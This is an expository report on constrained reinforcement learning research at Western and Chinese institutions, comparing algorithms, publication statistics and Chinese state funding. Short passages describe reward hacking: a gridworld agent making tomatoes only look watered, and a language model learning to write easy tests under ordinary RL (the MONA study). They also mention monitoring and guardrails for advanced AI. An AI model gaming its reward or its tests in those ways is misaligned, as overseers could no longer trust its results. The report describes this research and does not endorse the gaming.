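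For example, a robot that will stay parked forever with h = −2 should have a value of −2. Without discounting, the rule sets the value to the larger of −2 and the current estimate, so an initial guess of +5 stays at +5. With γ = 0.9, the estimate moves from 5 to 4.3, then to 3.67, and the error shrinks by 10% with each update.

A drawback of discounting is that it gives distant dangers less weight. Suppose a robot with h = −2 is certain to reach h = +0.3 and stay there. With γ = 0.9, its value is positive one step before the violation but negative two steps before, so the agent would wrongly treat the earlier state as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value turns positive 13 steps before the violation.

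The Berkeley team applied the method to a simulated running animal with 18 state variables. By 2022, Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua had used a related method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning, in a task with 112 state variables. As in FISOR, the agent pursues reward only where safety is still possible. Ganai and colleagues present this approach as an answer to two weaknesses of the CMDP, which tolerates some violations and requires somebody to choose the cost limit.

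Reachability research continues outside China too. Sylvia Herbert, who worked on it at Berkeley in 2017, co-wrote the 2024 survey at the University of California, San Diego. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes learned safety filters that keep a four-legged robot with 36 state variables upright while people pull hard on it. But a learned score approximates the exact calculation, so it lacks that calculation's guarantee.

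If random events give every state some small chance of an accident, the worst case no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones, and an agent does better to estimate the probability of a violation. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) does this with two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward, and a recovery policy trained only to reduce danger takes over whenever the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action is too high.

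A network called the safety critic estimates the risk, which is 1 if the agent is breaking the constraint now and otherwise γ_risk times the expected risk at the next step. If γ_risk is 0.8, a collision that is certain to happen in three steps gives a risk of 0.51, and one that is certain in six steps gives 0.26. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over in the first case but not the second. The critic first learns from recorded violations, which engineers can stage under supervision, so the robot doesn't have to make all these mistakes itself.

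The handover complicates learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot away. If the training data contained the turn instead of the proposed action, the task policy would never learn what its own proposal led to and might keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action, so the task policy learns that proposing to drive into the wall leads to a turn away from it.

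Recovery RL, a paper from Berkeley, Stanford and Google, compares its method with five earlier ones, some of which used constraints and some penalties. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Formally, the problem is still a CMDP, with a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

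Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened at Berkeley in 2016, doubt that designers can write down the right objective. CHAI's *Our Research* states that "no one knows how to turn 'be good for humanity' into an optimization problem". A constrained agent takes its reward, cost and limit as given. CHAI researchers study assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward that only the person knows.

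Asking can be worthwhile when a robot is uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose a delivery robot's fast trip is worth 10 if its owner doesn't mind close passes and −10 if she does. A slow trip is worth 6 either way, and asking her first subtracts 1. If the robot puts the chance that she minds at 10%, going fast is worth 8 on average, going slow 6, and asking first 8.6. If it put that chance at zero, it would never ask.

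*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended such games from around ten possible goals to more than 10^400. The assistant helps somebody build a house in a version of Minecraft but can't see the plan. An assistant trained with PPO failed at this. Most of the blocks it placed or broke early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, much like the Safety Gym agents that stayed safe by barely moving.

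AssistanceZero learns to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158, while PPO made no difference. Human players also needed fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But the game is far simpler than ordinary life, and an assistant needs an accurate model of human behaviour to learn from.

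CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) suggested fifteen poster topics, including assistance games, interpretability, guardrails for language models and formal verification. Constrained RL was not among them, although the organisers welcomed other subjects.

### Carnegie Mellon

At CMU, Ding Zhao's group tried to remove the instability of Lagrangian training. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide each update into two steps. The algorithm first works out the best probability for each action, ignoring the fact that a neural network will have to represent the answer. These probabilities are proportional to

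old probability × exp((expected reward − λ × expected cost) / τ)

where τ controls how far the new policy may depart from the old one. Solving a small convex problem, which has no misleading local optima, gives λ and τ directly. In the second step, the network learns to reproduce these probabilities, which is ordinary supervised learning.

Suppose the delivery robot goes fast on 20% of trips and, for simplicity, τ stays at 1. If λ were 0, the formula would raise that share to 93%, at an average cost of 3.8, which is above the limit of 2. A λ of 1.10 brings the share to one third, where the average cost meets the limit. This λ is lower than the 4/3 of the original problem because the pull towards the old, slower policy also holds down the share of fast trips. The algorithm calculates λ at once, instead of raising and lowering it over many trips.

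Liu and colleagues, some of them from outside CMU, report that their method satisfied constraints better than earlier methods on a range of simulated robots and learned from less experience. Zhao's group has also published a software library, FSRL, which Wachi and colleagues list with OmniSafe and SafePO as a source of ready-made code for CPO.

The group's 2023 DSRL collection supplies recorded data for agents that learn without acting. The American group made some of the recordings in Safety Gymnasium, a Chinese simulator, and the Tsinghua-led team then tested its FISOR algorithm on 26 tasks from the collection.

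Changliu Liu's group at CMU works on state-wise constraints, which limit the cost at each step rather than the total. Suppose two robots each make a trip of 100 steps with a total cost of 2. One has a cost of 0.02 at every step. The other has a cost of 2 at the step when it hits somebody and 0 at the rest. Both robots meet a limit of 2 on the total, but the second breaks a limit of 0.1 at any step.

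CPO can limit only a sum of costs, so the group's State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) turns the highest cost of a trip into a sum. The agent tracks the highest cost so far and counts only the increases in it. If the costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9, the highest cost. The algorithm can then limit this sum much as CPO limits ordinary cost.

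SCPO still guarantees only that the expected highest cost stays within the limit. A robot whose highest cost is 2 on one trip in 20 and 0 on the others has an expected highest cost of 0.1, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.1 despite its occasional accidents. The group's next algorithm, Absolute SCPO, aims to keep the highest cost itself within the limit with high probability, which is closer to what most people mean by safe.

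Neither version prevents accidents while the agent is learning. According to the Carnegie Mellon group's project page, *State-wise Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, a third algorithm called S-3PO avoids all violations during training. A monitor keeps exploration safe, and an "imaginary" cost teaches the agent to respect the limits itself. The monitor plays a similar role to the recovery policy in Recovery RL.

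The group published its own benchmark, GUARD, in 2024, so Peking University is not alone in building shared tests. GUARD offers a choice of robots, tasks and constraints, and includes the group's own implementations of the main algorithms. The project page dates the state-wise RL project to 2023–2025. The group has remained interested in physical safety as the machines have changed. Its continuing projects include one on the safety and dexterity of humanoid robots, begun in 2023, and one on robots that use software tools, begun in 2025.

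### DeepMind

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) replaced a single limit on total cost with a separate limit for every state. Two of its four authors worked at DeepMind, one at Google Brain and one at Facebook, although people often credit the paper to DeepMind.

The method starts from a policy that is already safe. Suppose the delivery robot must cross five streets with a total cost of at most 10, and its cautious starting policy has a cost of 1 per street. That leaves 5 units to spare, or one extra unit per street. The robot's remaining allowance is then 10 at the start, 8 after the first street, and 6, 4, 2 and 0 after the others. This series of allowances is the Lyapunov function, a term from the study of stability. At each street, the robot may choose any action for which

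cost now + expected allowance afterwards ≤ allowance now

Here, that permits a cost of up to 2 per street. If the robot obeys the rule everywhere, the expected total can't exceed 10, and the robot can check each choice without adding up the whole journey. But the rule can be too strict, because it forbids a cost of 4 on the first street even if lower costs later would keep the expected total within 10. It also requires a safe starting policy, which an engineer may not have.

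Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, studied the step size η in the Lagrangian rule. If η is too small, the agent keeps breaking the limit for a long time, and if it is too large, λ oscillates. Their agent updates λ and the policy, calculates how a slightly different η would have changed the result, and adjusts η accordingly. They treated the limit as soft because, they argued, engineers often set limits in complex systems that no useful policy can meet, and many violations are undesirable but not catastrophic.

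Other DeepMind researchers were already concerned with objectives that designers specify wrongly. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built small test environments, some of which measure what the designers want with a score hidden from the agent, separate from the reward it sees. In one of these, an agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by stepping onto a bucket. A cost limit would help only if the designer had foreseen this and attached a cost to stepping onto the bucket.

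DeepMind's safety research in 2025 continued in that direction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah and colleagues, concentrates on people who misuse powerful AI and on AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It proposes using AI to help people judge an AI system's work and monitoring the system in case training fails.

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reward an AI system for each step on its own and add an overseer's opinion of whether the step will be useful later. In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary RL teaches it to write easy tests, because the final reward also reinforces the earlier step. Under MONA, the program's later success adds nothing to the reward for writing the tests. MONA, too, restricts what an agent can learn, but it has no separate cost or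 limit d.

### Mila

Researchers at Mila apply constraints to deep learning in general, not just to agents. Cooper, a library that Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues described in 2025, adds Lagrangian methods to the widely used PyTorch software. A developer specifies what to minimise and the requirements the trained network must meet, such as a maximum size or a minimum accuracy for some group of people. Cooper then updates the network and the multipliers together.

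Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argued for this in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025). They object to fixed penalty weights because the right weight may not exist and searching for a good one wastes time and computing power, which are much the same objections as those raised in RL.

Methods from one field don't always work in the other. In a 2022 paper on making networks smaller, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues at Mila proposed resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the network meets its size requirement, so that earlier violations don't make it smaller than it needs to be.

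The delivery robot would do badly under the same rule. Starting from λ = 0 with a step size of 0.5, it would make two fast trips and one slow one, reset λ to zero because the slow trip was within the limit, and start again. Its average cost would be 3 instead of the permitted 2, because each reset erases the running total of excess cost. A network's size needs no running total because it is the same at every measurement.

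Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, co-wrote that 2022 paper, but his present safety work concerns much more powerful systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to develop it. They proposed using it as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm and block the action if the probability is too high. Recovery RL applies much the same test to a robot's risk of collision.

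### Who moved on?

| Group | Type of constraint | Application | Main output | Direction in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Every moment; probability of a violation | Drones, aircraft, robot arms | Theory, algorithms | Uncertain objectives, assistance games (CHAI) |
| CMU | Average cost; every moment | Mostly simulated robots | Algorithms, datasets, a benchmark | Humanoid robots, robots that use tools |
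| DeepMind | Average cost, sometimes as a soft limit | Simulated control tasks | Theory, algorithms | Oversight and monitoring of advanced AI |
| Mila | Any measurable requirement | Deep learning in general | A software library | Constrained deep learning; AI without goals |
| Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities | Mostly average cost; every moment in FISOR | Simulated robots, driving, chatbots | Algorithms, libraries, a benchmark | Language models, robots that take instructions |

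DeepMind best supports the claim that Western groups moved on. Its two constraint papers date from 2018 and 2020, and oversight has since become far more prominent in its safety work. OpenAI's neglect of its Safety Gym code also supports the claim.

CHAI's researchers at Berkeley started with uncertain objectives, so it is wrong to say they abandoned constrained RL in favor of these. Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games to work from 2014 and 2016, before CPO appeared. At CMU, the state-wise project began only in 2023, the year the Peking University group released OmniSafe. Mila moved toward constrained methods, and released both its library and its position paper in 2025.

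Other European and American groups have also kept working on the subject. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) describes a method, tested on real hardware, that keeps expected cost within its limit throughout training by checking each policy against several plausible models of the robot. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania helped develop the theory of Lagrangian methods for RL, and in 2025 a group there that included Alejandro Ribeiro applied those methods to language models.

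The Chinese groups have also branched out. Jiaming Ji, who co-wrote OmniSafe, led a broad survey of AI alignment in 2023 and later studied why language models tend to slip back towards their original behaviour after safety training. *Safe RLHF* and *SafeVLA* brought constraints into newer fields. Researchers at Peking University widened their interests much as their Western counterparts did, but they kept using the Lagrange multiplier and building the software others need to use it.

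## Is China ahead, and by what measure?

A country can be called strong in a research subject because it publishes the most papers, receives the most citations, makes the software everyone uses, or had the main ideas first. In constrained RL, China has a good claim to lead in software but a poor claim to have had the main ideas first. The evidence on papers and citations is only indirect, because nobody seems to have published a count of constrained RL papers by country.

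Reviewers have also sorted the literature by risk. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) narrowed thousands of papers from 2017 to 2022 down to 72 and studied the kinds of risk they deal with. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) grouped 383 AI safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, by the risk they address and the type of method they propose.

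Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms tend to occur together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. One is safe RL, whose papers mostly concern controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments. The other three concern AI's effects on people and society, the reliability of classifiers, and attacks designed to fool neural networks. National figures for AI safety therefore include constrained RL but mostly measure work on other topics.

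### Papers and citations

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its Research Almanac counts English-language articles by the country of the authors' employers, so a Chinese researcher at Stanford counts for the United States. Besides AI safety, ETO covers autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of several cooperating agents. The figures below are for 2019 to 2024.

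| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety: articles (share of world total) | 11,829 (21%) | 6,772 (12%) |
| AI safety: growth | 66% | 365% |
| AI safety: citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| AI safety: share of the most-cited tenth | 30% | 16% |
| Autonomy: articles (share of world total) | 3,989 (18%) | 4,355 (19%) |
| Autonomy: growth | 28% | 268% |
| Autonomy: citations per article | 29.6 | 23.8 |
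| Autonomy: share of the most-cited tenth | 26% | 26% |

Over several years, the United States has published far more articles on AI safety than China, while China has published slightly more on autonomy. These totals understate China's current position because its output is growing much faster. If each country's output grew linearly, China published about three quarters as many AI safety articles as the United States in 2024 and about 1.5 times as many on autonomy. But growth alone is weak evidence of a lead, since India's AI safety output grew by 1,481% and its articles average only 13 citations.

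American articles have more citations on average in both subjects, but a few famous papers can raise an average a great deal. In AI safety, nearly the same share of Chinese and American articles reach the most-cited tenth for their year (13.5% and 13.9%). Within that tenth, American articles average 235 citations and Chinese ones 172.

Universities show the same pattern. Carnegie Mellon published the most AI safety articles (646), followed by Tsinghua (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Tsinghua has the most articles in the most-cited tenth, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's average 366 citations each, compared with 163 for Tsinghua's. In autonomy, Tsinghua leads on both counts, with 331 articles in all and 93 in the most-cited tenth.

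Neither Peking University nor Zhejiang University is in the top ten of any of these four lists, yet the group behind OmniSafe and Safety Gymnasium works at Peking, and CUP came largely from Zhejiang. Since the top tens leave out Peking, which has the most visible group in constrained RL, the lists' national totals are also a weak guide to that subject.

The American share of AI safety articles seems to have fallen sharply across editions of the Almanac. It was 40% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, 30% in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, and 21% in the latest edition. China's share was 12% in all three.

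Much of this decline can't be real. The first edition had about 30,000 articles, and 40% of that is roughly 12,000 American articles, slightly more than the 11,829 in the latest edition. American output was growing, so replacing 2017 and 2018 with 2023 and 2024 should have raised the total. A change in the data is a likelier cause. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information on authors' employers, among other revisions. Comparing countries within one edition is safer than relying on any trend across editions.

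### A Chinese monopoly or an American lead?

The results are far more lopsided in the 2026 update of the Critical Technology Tracker, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The tracker counts only the most-cited 10% of papers from 2021 to 2025, and by that measure China ranks first in 69 of 74 technologies. ASPI also rates the risk that one country will gain a monopoly in each technology. A high rating means that the leading country publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. Advanced robotics and the operation of autonomous systems both moved from medium to high in this update, with China as the leader.

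That is hard to reconcile with ETO's figures for autonomy research, where China and the United States each have about 26% of the most-cited 10% of papers. Of ETO's top ten institutions for highly cited autonomy research, four are in mainland China and five are in the United States.

Older research points the other way. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, which used data up to 2019, found that the United States had a disproportionate share of the top work in deep RL and in AI ethics and safety, while China had a disproportionate share in computer vision and in applications to surveillance and industry. Across AI as a whole, China had by then matched the United States in the number of publications among the most-cited 5%, after producing half as many in 2010. Its share of papers at 13 leading AI conferences had risen from 13% to 31%, while the American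 share had fallen from 55% to 51%.

Constrained RL belongs to both deep RL and AI safety, so this is some evidence that Chinese strength in it, if real, came after 2019. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) likewise found the United States ahead in robustness, interpretability and reward learning, the three areas it examined. Chinese research on robustness was growing quickly, but China was much further behind in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

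China could have been leading or trailing in constrained RL without much effect on the robustness totals, even though "safe exploration" was one of the search terms. Of the 6,154 papers in the three robustness clusters, 4,406 were in one that dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, such as a photograph altered so that a computer misidentifies it. Toner and Acharya also warned that some safety research using deep RL might be in ordinary deep RL clusters, which they left out.

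### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each organisation defines a subject. ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. This includes explainability, bias and some governance work. CSET staff labelled sample articles using this definition, and a trained classifier then labelled the whole collection. Articles whose main evidence is benchmark gains are less likely to qualify.

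This last rule may cause ETO's classifier to miss a good part of the field. A typical paper on constrained RL proposes an algorithm and shows that it earns more reward, or breaks the limit less often, than other algorithms on a set of simulated tasks. If Chinese groups publish more papers of this type than American groups do, the classifier would miss more Chinese papers.

Differences in how ETO and ASPI define the field probably also explain most of the gap between them on autonomous machines. ETO treats autonomy as a slice of AI research, while ASPI groups robotics and autonomous systems with defence, space and transportation, and so may count engineering papers that involve little AI. ASPI's later period also favours China, but not by enough to explain the gap. Even in 2024, China's lead in autonomy articles was about three to two on the straight-line estimate, far from three to one.

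How joint papers are counted makes less difference than one might expect. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts once for every country where at least one author has an employer. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), for example, has eight authors, three at the Technical University of Munich, two at Peking University, one at Tongji University in Shanghai and two in London. ETO's rule gives Germany, China and Britain one article each. Dividing the credit by author would give Germany and China three eighths each and Britain a quarter, while counting by first author would give the whole paper to Germany.

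CSET found that 24% of each country's highly cited AI publications in 2019 were collaborations between the United States and China. If the same share held for autonomy, about 140 of the roughly 590 highly cited articles credited to each country would be joint papers counted for both. Removing them would lower both totals but leave the countries level, so joint papers can't explain ASPI's very different result.

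The Almanac undercounts China's total output because it leaves out articles without an English title or abstract. Toner and Acharya's data included a large Chinese database, and they also tried their search terms in Chinese but found no further clusters. This suggested to them that Chinese researchers on these topics either publish in English or cite enough English papers to end up in the same clusters. The best-known Chinese papers on constrained RL are in English, so the Almanac's omission probably has little effect on this subject.

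The ranking can change with how citations are counted, even for the same articles. Tsinghua has more AI safety articles in the most-cited tenth than Carnegie Mellon, but Carnegie Mellon's articles in that group have about 46,000 citations in total, compared with about 24,000 for Tsinghua's. The source of the citations also matters. According to CSET, highly cited Chinese AI publications received only 35% of their citations from outside China. A large domestic research community can make a paper highly cited even if it has little influence abroad, though citations from Chinese researchers still have some value.

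ETO staff warn against using the Almanac alone to decide which country is "ahead". For constrained RL, the fairest conclusion is that China is a major producer of papers and that its output has probably grown faster than America's. It is unknown whether China publishes the most papers, and the wider figures give no good reason to think its papers are the most influential.

### Who makes the tools?

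The case for China is much stronger in shared software such as Safety Gymnasium and OmniSafe, which researchers abroad use or recommend, though Carnegie Mellon has built shared tools too. A library is weak evidence of the size of a national research community, because a dozen people can write one that thousands use. But the Peking group's software makes China important to the subject even if American universities publish just as many papers.

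### Who had the ideas?

Thirteen of the algorithms in OmniSafe learn only from the current policy's experience. They include CPO and the basic Lagrangian methods, from which much of the later work descends. Some are the same method built on different standard algorithms, which leaves ten distinct methods. To show where these came from, the table gives each one's year of publication and its first author's employer at the time.

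| Year | Method | First author's employer | Versions in OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CPO | University of California, Berkeley | 1 |
| 2019 | Basic Lagrangian methods | OpenAI | 3 |
| 2019 | RCPO | Technion, Israel | 1 |
| 2020 | IPO | University of California, Davis | 1 |
| 2020 | Projection-based CPO | Princeton University | 1 |
| 2020 | PID-controlled multiplier | University of California, Berkeley | 2 |
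| 2020 | FOCOPS | New York University | 1 |
| 2021 | CRPO | Ohio State University | 1 |
| 2022 | CUP | Zhejiang University | 1 |
| 2022 | P3O | Tsinghua University | 1 |

CPO and the basic Lagrangian methods are the founding methods of the deep-learning period, and both are American. The Lagrange multiplier is far older, but OpenAI contributed the deep-learning versions that others later used for comparison. The remaining eight methods are later variants or alternatives. Projection-based CPO, FOCOPS and CUP develop CPO's idea of a limited update, while RCPO and the PID method change how the multiplier works. IPO adds a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit, and P3O penalises only the cost above the limit. CRPO uses no multiplier and switches between raising reward and lowering cost. Five of these eight methods came from the United States, one from Israel and two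 from China.

Both Chinese methods date from 2022, and none of the eight methods published before then had a first author at a Chinese institution. Two papers are too few to establish a trend, but their dates fit CSET's account of American dominance up to 2019.

Six more algorithms in OmniSafe are versions of three methods whose nationality depends on how they are counted. One, which ends episodes early, has a first author who worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The other two, *Saute RL* and its successor Simmer, came from the British research arm of Huawei, a Chinese company. All three are Chinese if Hong Kong counts as part of China and a laboratory is assigned to its parent company's country, but none are if Hong Kong is counted separately and a laboratory is assigned to the country where it is located. China's total across all 13 methods is five under the first rule and two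 under the second.

The table leaves out the library's other 14 algorithms. Several of them just add a multiplier to a general-purpose algorithm, so it is unclear who should get credit for them.

Peking University researchers chose this list, and some of them also co-wrote CUP, so any favouritism would probably increase the Chinese share. The list is also biased against China, because a library published in 2023 concentrates on established algorithms and can't include later ones such as FISOR. The table is therefore decent evidence of who founded the subject but poor evidence of who leads it now.

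Surveys from outside China support the first of these conclusions. Kushwaha and colleagues, who work at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad and Meta, trace the framework to Altman's book. They cite the CPO paper and the 2018 Lyapunov paper for the growth of theory since then. They credit Dalal and colleagues (2018) with a safety layer for requirements that must hold at every moment. The layer replaces a dangerous action with a nearby safe one.

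*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey supervised by Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon, also cites the Lyapunov paper and the safety layer. Neither method came from China, and neither is among OmniSafe's 13, so adding them to that Peking list would make the field's origins look even less Chinese. The survey also cites the review by Gu and colleagues, which has three authors in China. For multi-agent learning, Kushwaha and colleagues name MACPO, whose first author, Shangding Gu, is listed in that review as a researcher in Munich. Independent surveys do cite Chinese institutions, but more for extensions and reviews than for founding methods.

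### Three tests for an explanation

Chinese universities joined a field with mostly American foundations, became major contributors within a few years, and built much of the field's shared software. This is a narrower claim than a general Chinese lead. An explanation should account for why it happened in China, why in constrained RL, and why at that time.

An explanation of China's strength in this field must identify something that China had more of than other countries, or used differently. Having many universities that work on AI safety is not enough, because Germany and India have them too, and each has more than 2,000 articles in ETO's count. The explanation must also account for the fact that much of the best-known Chinese work comes from one circle of collaborators. If one laboratory's choice of subject led to most of this work, a national cause may explain why the laboratory had money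 and students but not why it chose constraints. Work by separate groups at Tsinghua, such as FISOR, is therefore especially useful evidence for a national cause.

If ASPI is right that China leads in 69 of 74 technologies, general growth in Chinese science would be enough to explain a large output in constrained RL. A specific explanation is needed only if China does better in constrained RL than in neighbouring subjects, which is hard to establish without a count of papers by country. There is some indirect evidence that it does. ETO found in its first two editions that Chinese authors were less prevalent in AI safety than in AI research overall, and Toner and Acharya found them particularly far behind in interpretability. If constrained RL really is an exception within AI safety, a good explanation should predict more Chinese papers on constraints than on interpretability.

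Any explanation has to fit the timing. Altman's book appeared in 1999 and CPO in 2017, but the Chinese papers CUP and P3O came out in 2022, and OmniSafe, Safety Gymnasium and Safe RLHF followed in 2023. If research and writing took a year or two, something must have drawn Chinese groups into the subject by about 2020 or 2021. A cause that had existed for decades can help explain this only in combination with a change, such as new funding, a new tool or the arrival of particular people. A cause that appeared after 2023 can explain only why Chinese groups continued working on the subject.

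## Did state funding for robotics and self-driving cars produce it?

The argument that state funding produced this strength has four steps. The Chinese government makes robots and self-driving cars a priority, universities win grants to work on them, their laboratories need machines that can learn without injuring people, and constrained RL offers a way to train such machines. There is good evidence that the government prioritizes these fields and some evidence that universities win grants for them. The last two steps are more doubtful, because laboratories can make self-driving cars safe by other methods and can also study constrained RL without working on cars.

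### What the government asked for

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 (English translation in Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). The State Council called for China to develop self-driving vehicles, service robots, and unmanned ships and aircraft, and to speed up work on safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots.

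But the plan covers much else, including courts, elderly care, translation, computer chips and quantum computing. One of its eight branches of basic research is the control of unmanned systems, and RL is a single item in another branch. That item appears in the English text as "deep intensive learning", which almost certainly means deep reinforcement learning, since Chinese uses the same word for "intensify" and "reinforce".

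The plan's best-known figures are targets for the size of China's core AI industry, not research budgets. The industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. For research, the State Council proposed "1+N", one new national AI project alongside existing programmes. It wanted the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, to support "free exploration" in AI, and existing national key laboratories to take up the subject. It also asked universities to admit more master's and doctoral students in AI.

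The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the new project under the heading "Science and Technology Innovation 2030". Its first guide to the tasks it would fund was *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*. The guides for 2020, 2021 and 2022 have the same title apart from the year. The table shows how much state money each guide offered, the main tasks involving robots and vehicles, and the main places where RL appears.

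| Year | State money (yuan) | Tasks | Robots and vehicles | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 million | 16 | Perception and control for unmanned vehicles; skilled handling of objects | Strategic games with incomplete information |
| 2020 | 560 million | 22 | Cars that share control with a driver; unmanned swarms; home robots | General theory; brain-like networks; online teaching |
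| 2021 | 534 million | 21 | Controllers and computing units for unmanned systems | Causal reasoning; training many agents together |
| 2022 | 472 million | 16 | Cooperation between people and machines, including in driving; automated container ports | Games; decisions about crop insurance |

Together, the four guides offered 2.44 billion yuan, or about $350 million at seven yuan to the dollar. None of the 75 tasks mentions constrained RL, and few mention both RL and robots. One exception is the 2020 task on brain-like networks, which suggested drones and robots as test machines.

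The 2021 task on training many agents together may be the closest to constrained RL, because its topics included "safe interaction". But its targets had little to do with safety. Applicants had to train at least 1,000 agents in three or more complex scenarios and run at least 10% faster than the standard software in two or more games.

In 2020, the Ministry of Science and Technology funded a task on AI safety, but it concerned formal verification, software testing and defences against malicious inputs. A task on shared driving was closer to constrained RL. Its performance measures included "dynamic constraints" on driving behaviour and the time the system needs to compute a fail-safe strategy in an emergency. A team could have proposed either constrained RL or a conventional controller for this. The ministry also wanted home robots that could do at least 20 indoor jobs, with trials in at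 least 20 communities, care homes or similar places, but it set no target for collisions.

### Who chose the subject?

The terms of the grants matter as much as the topics. Applicants for the 2020 driving task had to raise at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan of state money. A project with 25 million yuan from the state, roughly the average per task that year, would have needed at least another 50 million. Those terms suit a consortium that includes a carmaker better than a few doctoral students working on a new algorithm.

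Basic research needed no matching funds, and applicants had more freedom to choose their topics. One 2020 task offered up to ten projects to researchers born in 1980 or later, who could choose from a long list that included deep RL, explainable learning and learning from few examples. In 2022, the Ministry of Science and Technology set aside 40 million yuan for up to eight projects led by young scientists, with at most 5 million for each. The topics were again broad, and included making AI "safe and trustworthy".

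Constrained RL would have fitted either scheme, but in both, the researcher chose the subject and the state agreed to fund it. That influence is too weak to support the argument. If a young researcher at Tsinghua proposed constrained RL because she had read the CPO paper from Berkeley, the grant would explain how she funded the work but not where she got the idea.

The guides may better explain why Chinese groups built so much of the field's shared software. In 2018, the ministry encouraged applicants in basic research to release their code and data. By 2020, it had made release one of the targets for most basic research tasks, and in 2021 it added that the released work should have some influence, measured by downloads and registered users. A group assessed this way has a good reason to write a library that others will use, such as OmniSafe. This explanation would be stronger with evidence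 that the Peking University group behind OmniSafe held one of these grants.

The timing fits fairly well. Projects from the 2018 guide were to last three to five years, so their teams should have been at work by 2020 or 2021, when Chinese groups took up constrained RL. Newer support may help keep Chinese groups working on robots, but it came too late to have drawn them in or to explain CUP or OmniSafe. The government added embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body, to its list of future industries in March 2025. The national AI programme was still inviting proposals in November 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025), and opened another round in June 2026, which NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026)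 advertised to the university's staff.

Explainable AI fits poorly with the idea that state priorities determine what Chinese researchers are good at. The ministry named explainability in all four guides. NSFC also has a programme whose stated targets are poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data, according to CSET's translation, *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). Yet Toner and Acharya found China especially far behind in interpretability, a closely related subject. Their study dates from 2022, so some of this funding may not have had time to produce results. Still, if official priorities determined research strengths, we would expect China to be stronger in explaining AI than in constraining it, and the limited evidence suggests the opposite.

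### What a funding note can show

Researchers usually name their funders in their papers. The two papers below are a very small, non-random sample, but they show what these funding notes contain.

| Paper | Funders | Type of grant | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Hubei University | NSFC; Hubei University | Two national research grants; one for reforming postgraduate teaching | Self-driving cars |
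| Wang and colleagues, China University of Mining and Technology | NSFC; Jiangsu Province | Two national research grants; one provincial research and development grant | Survey covering driving, robots, factories, power and health care |

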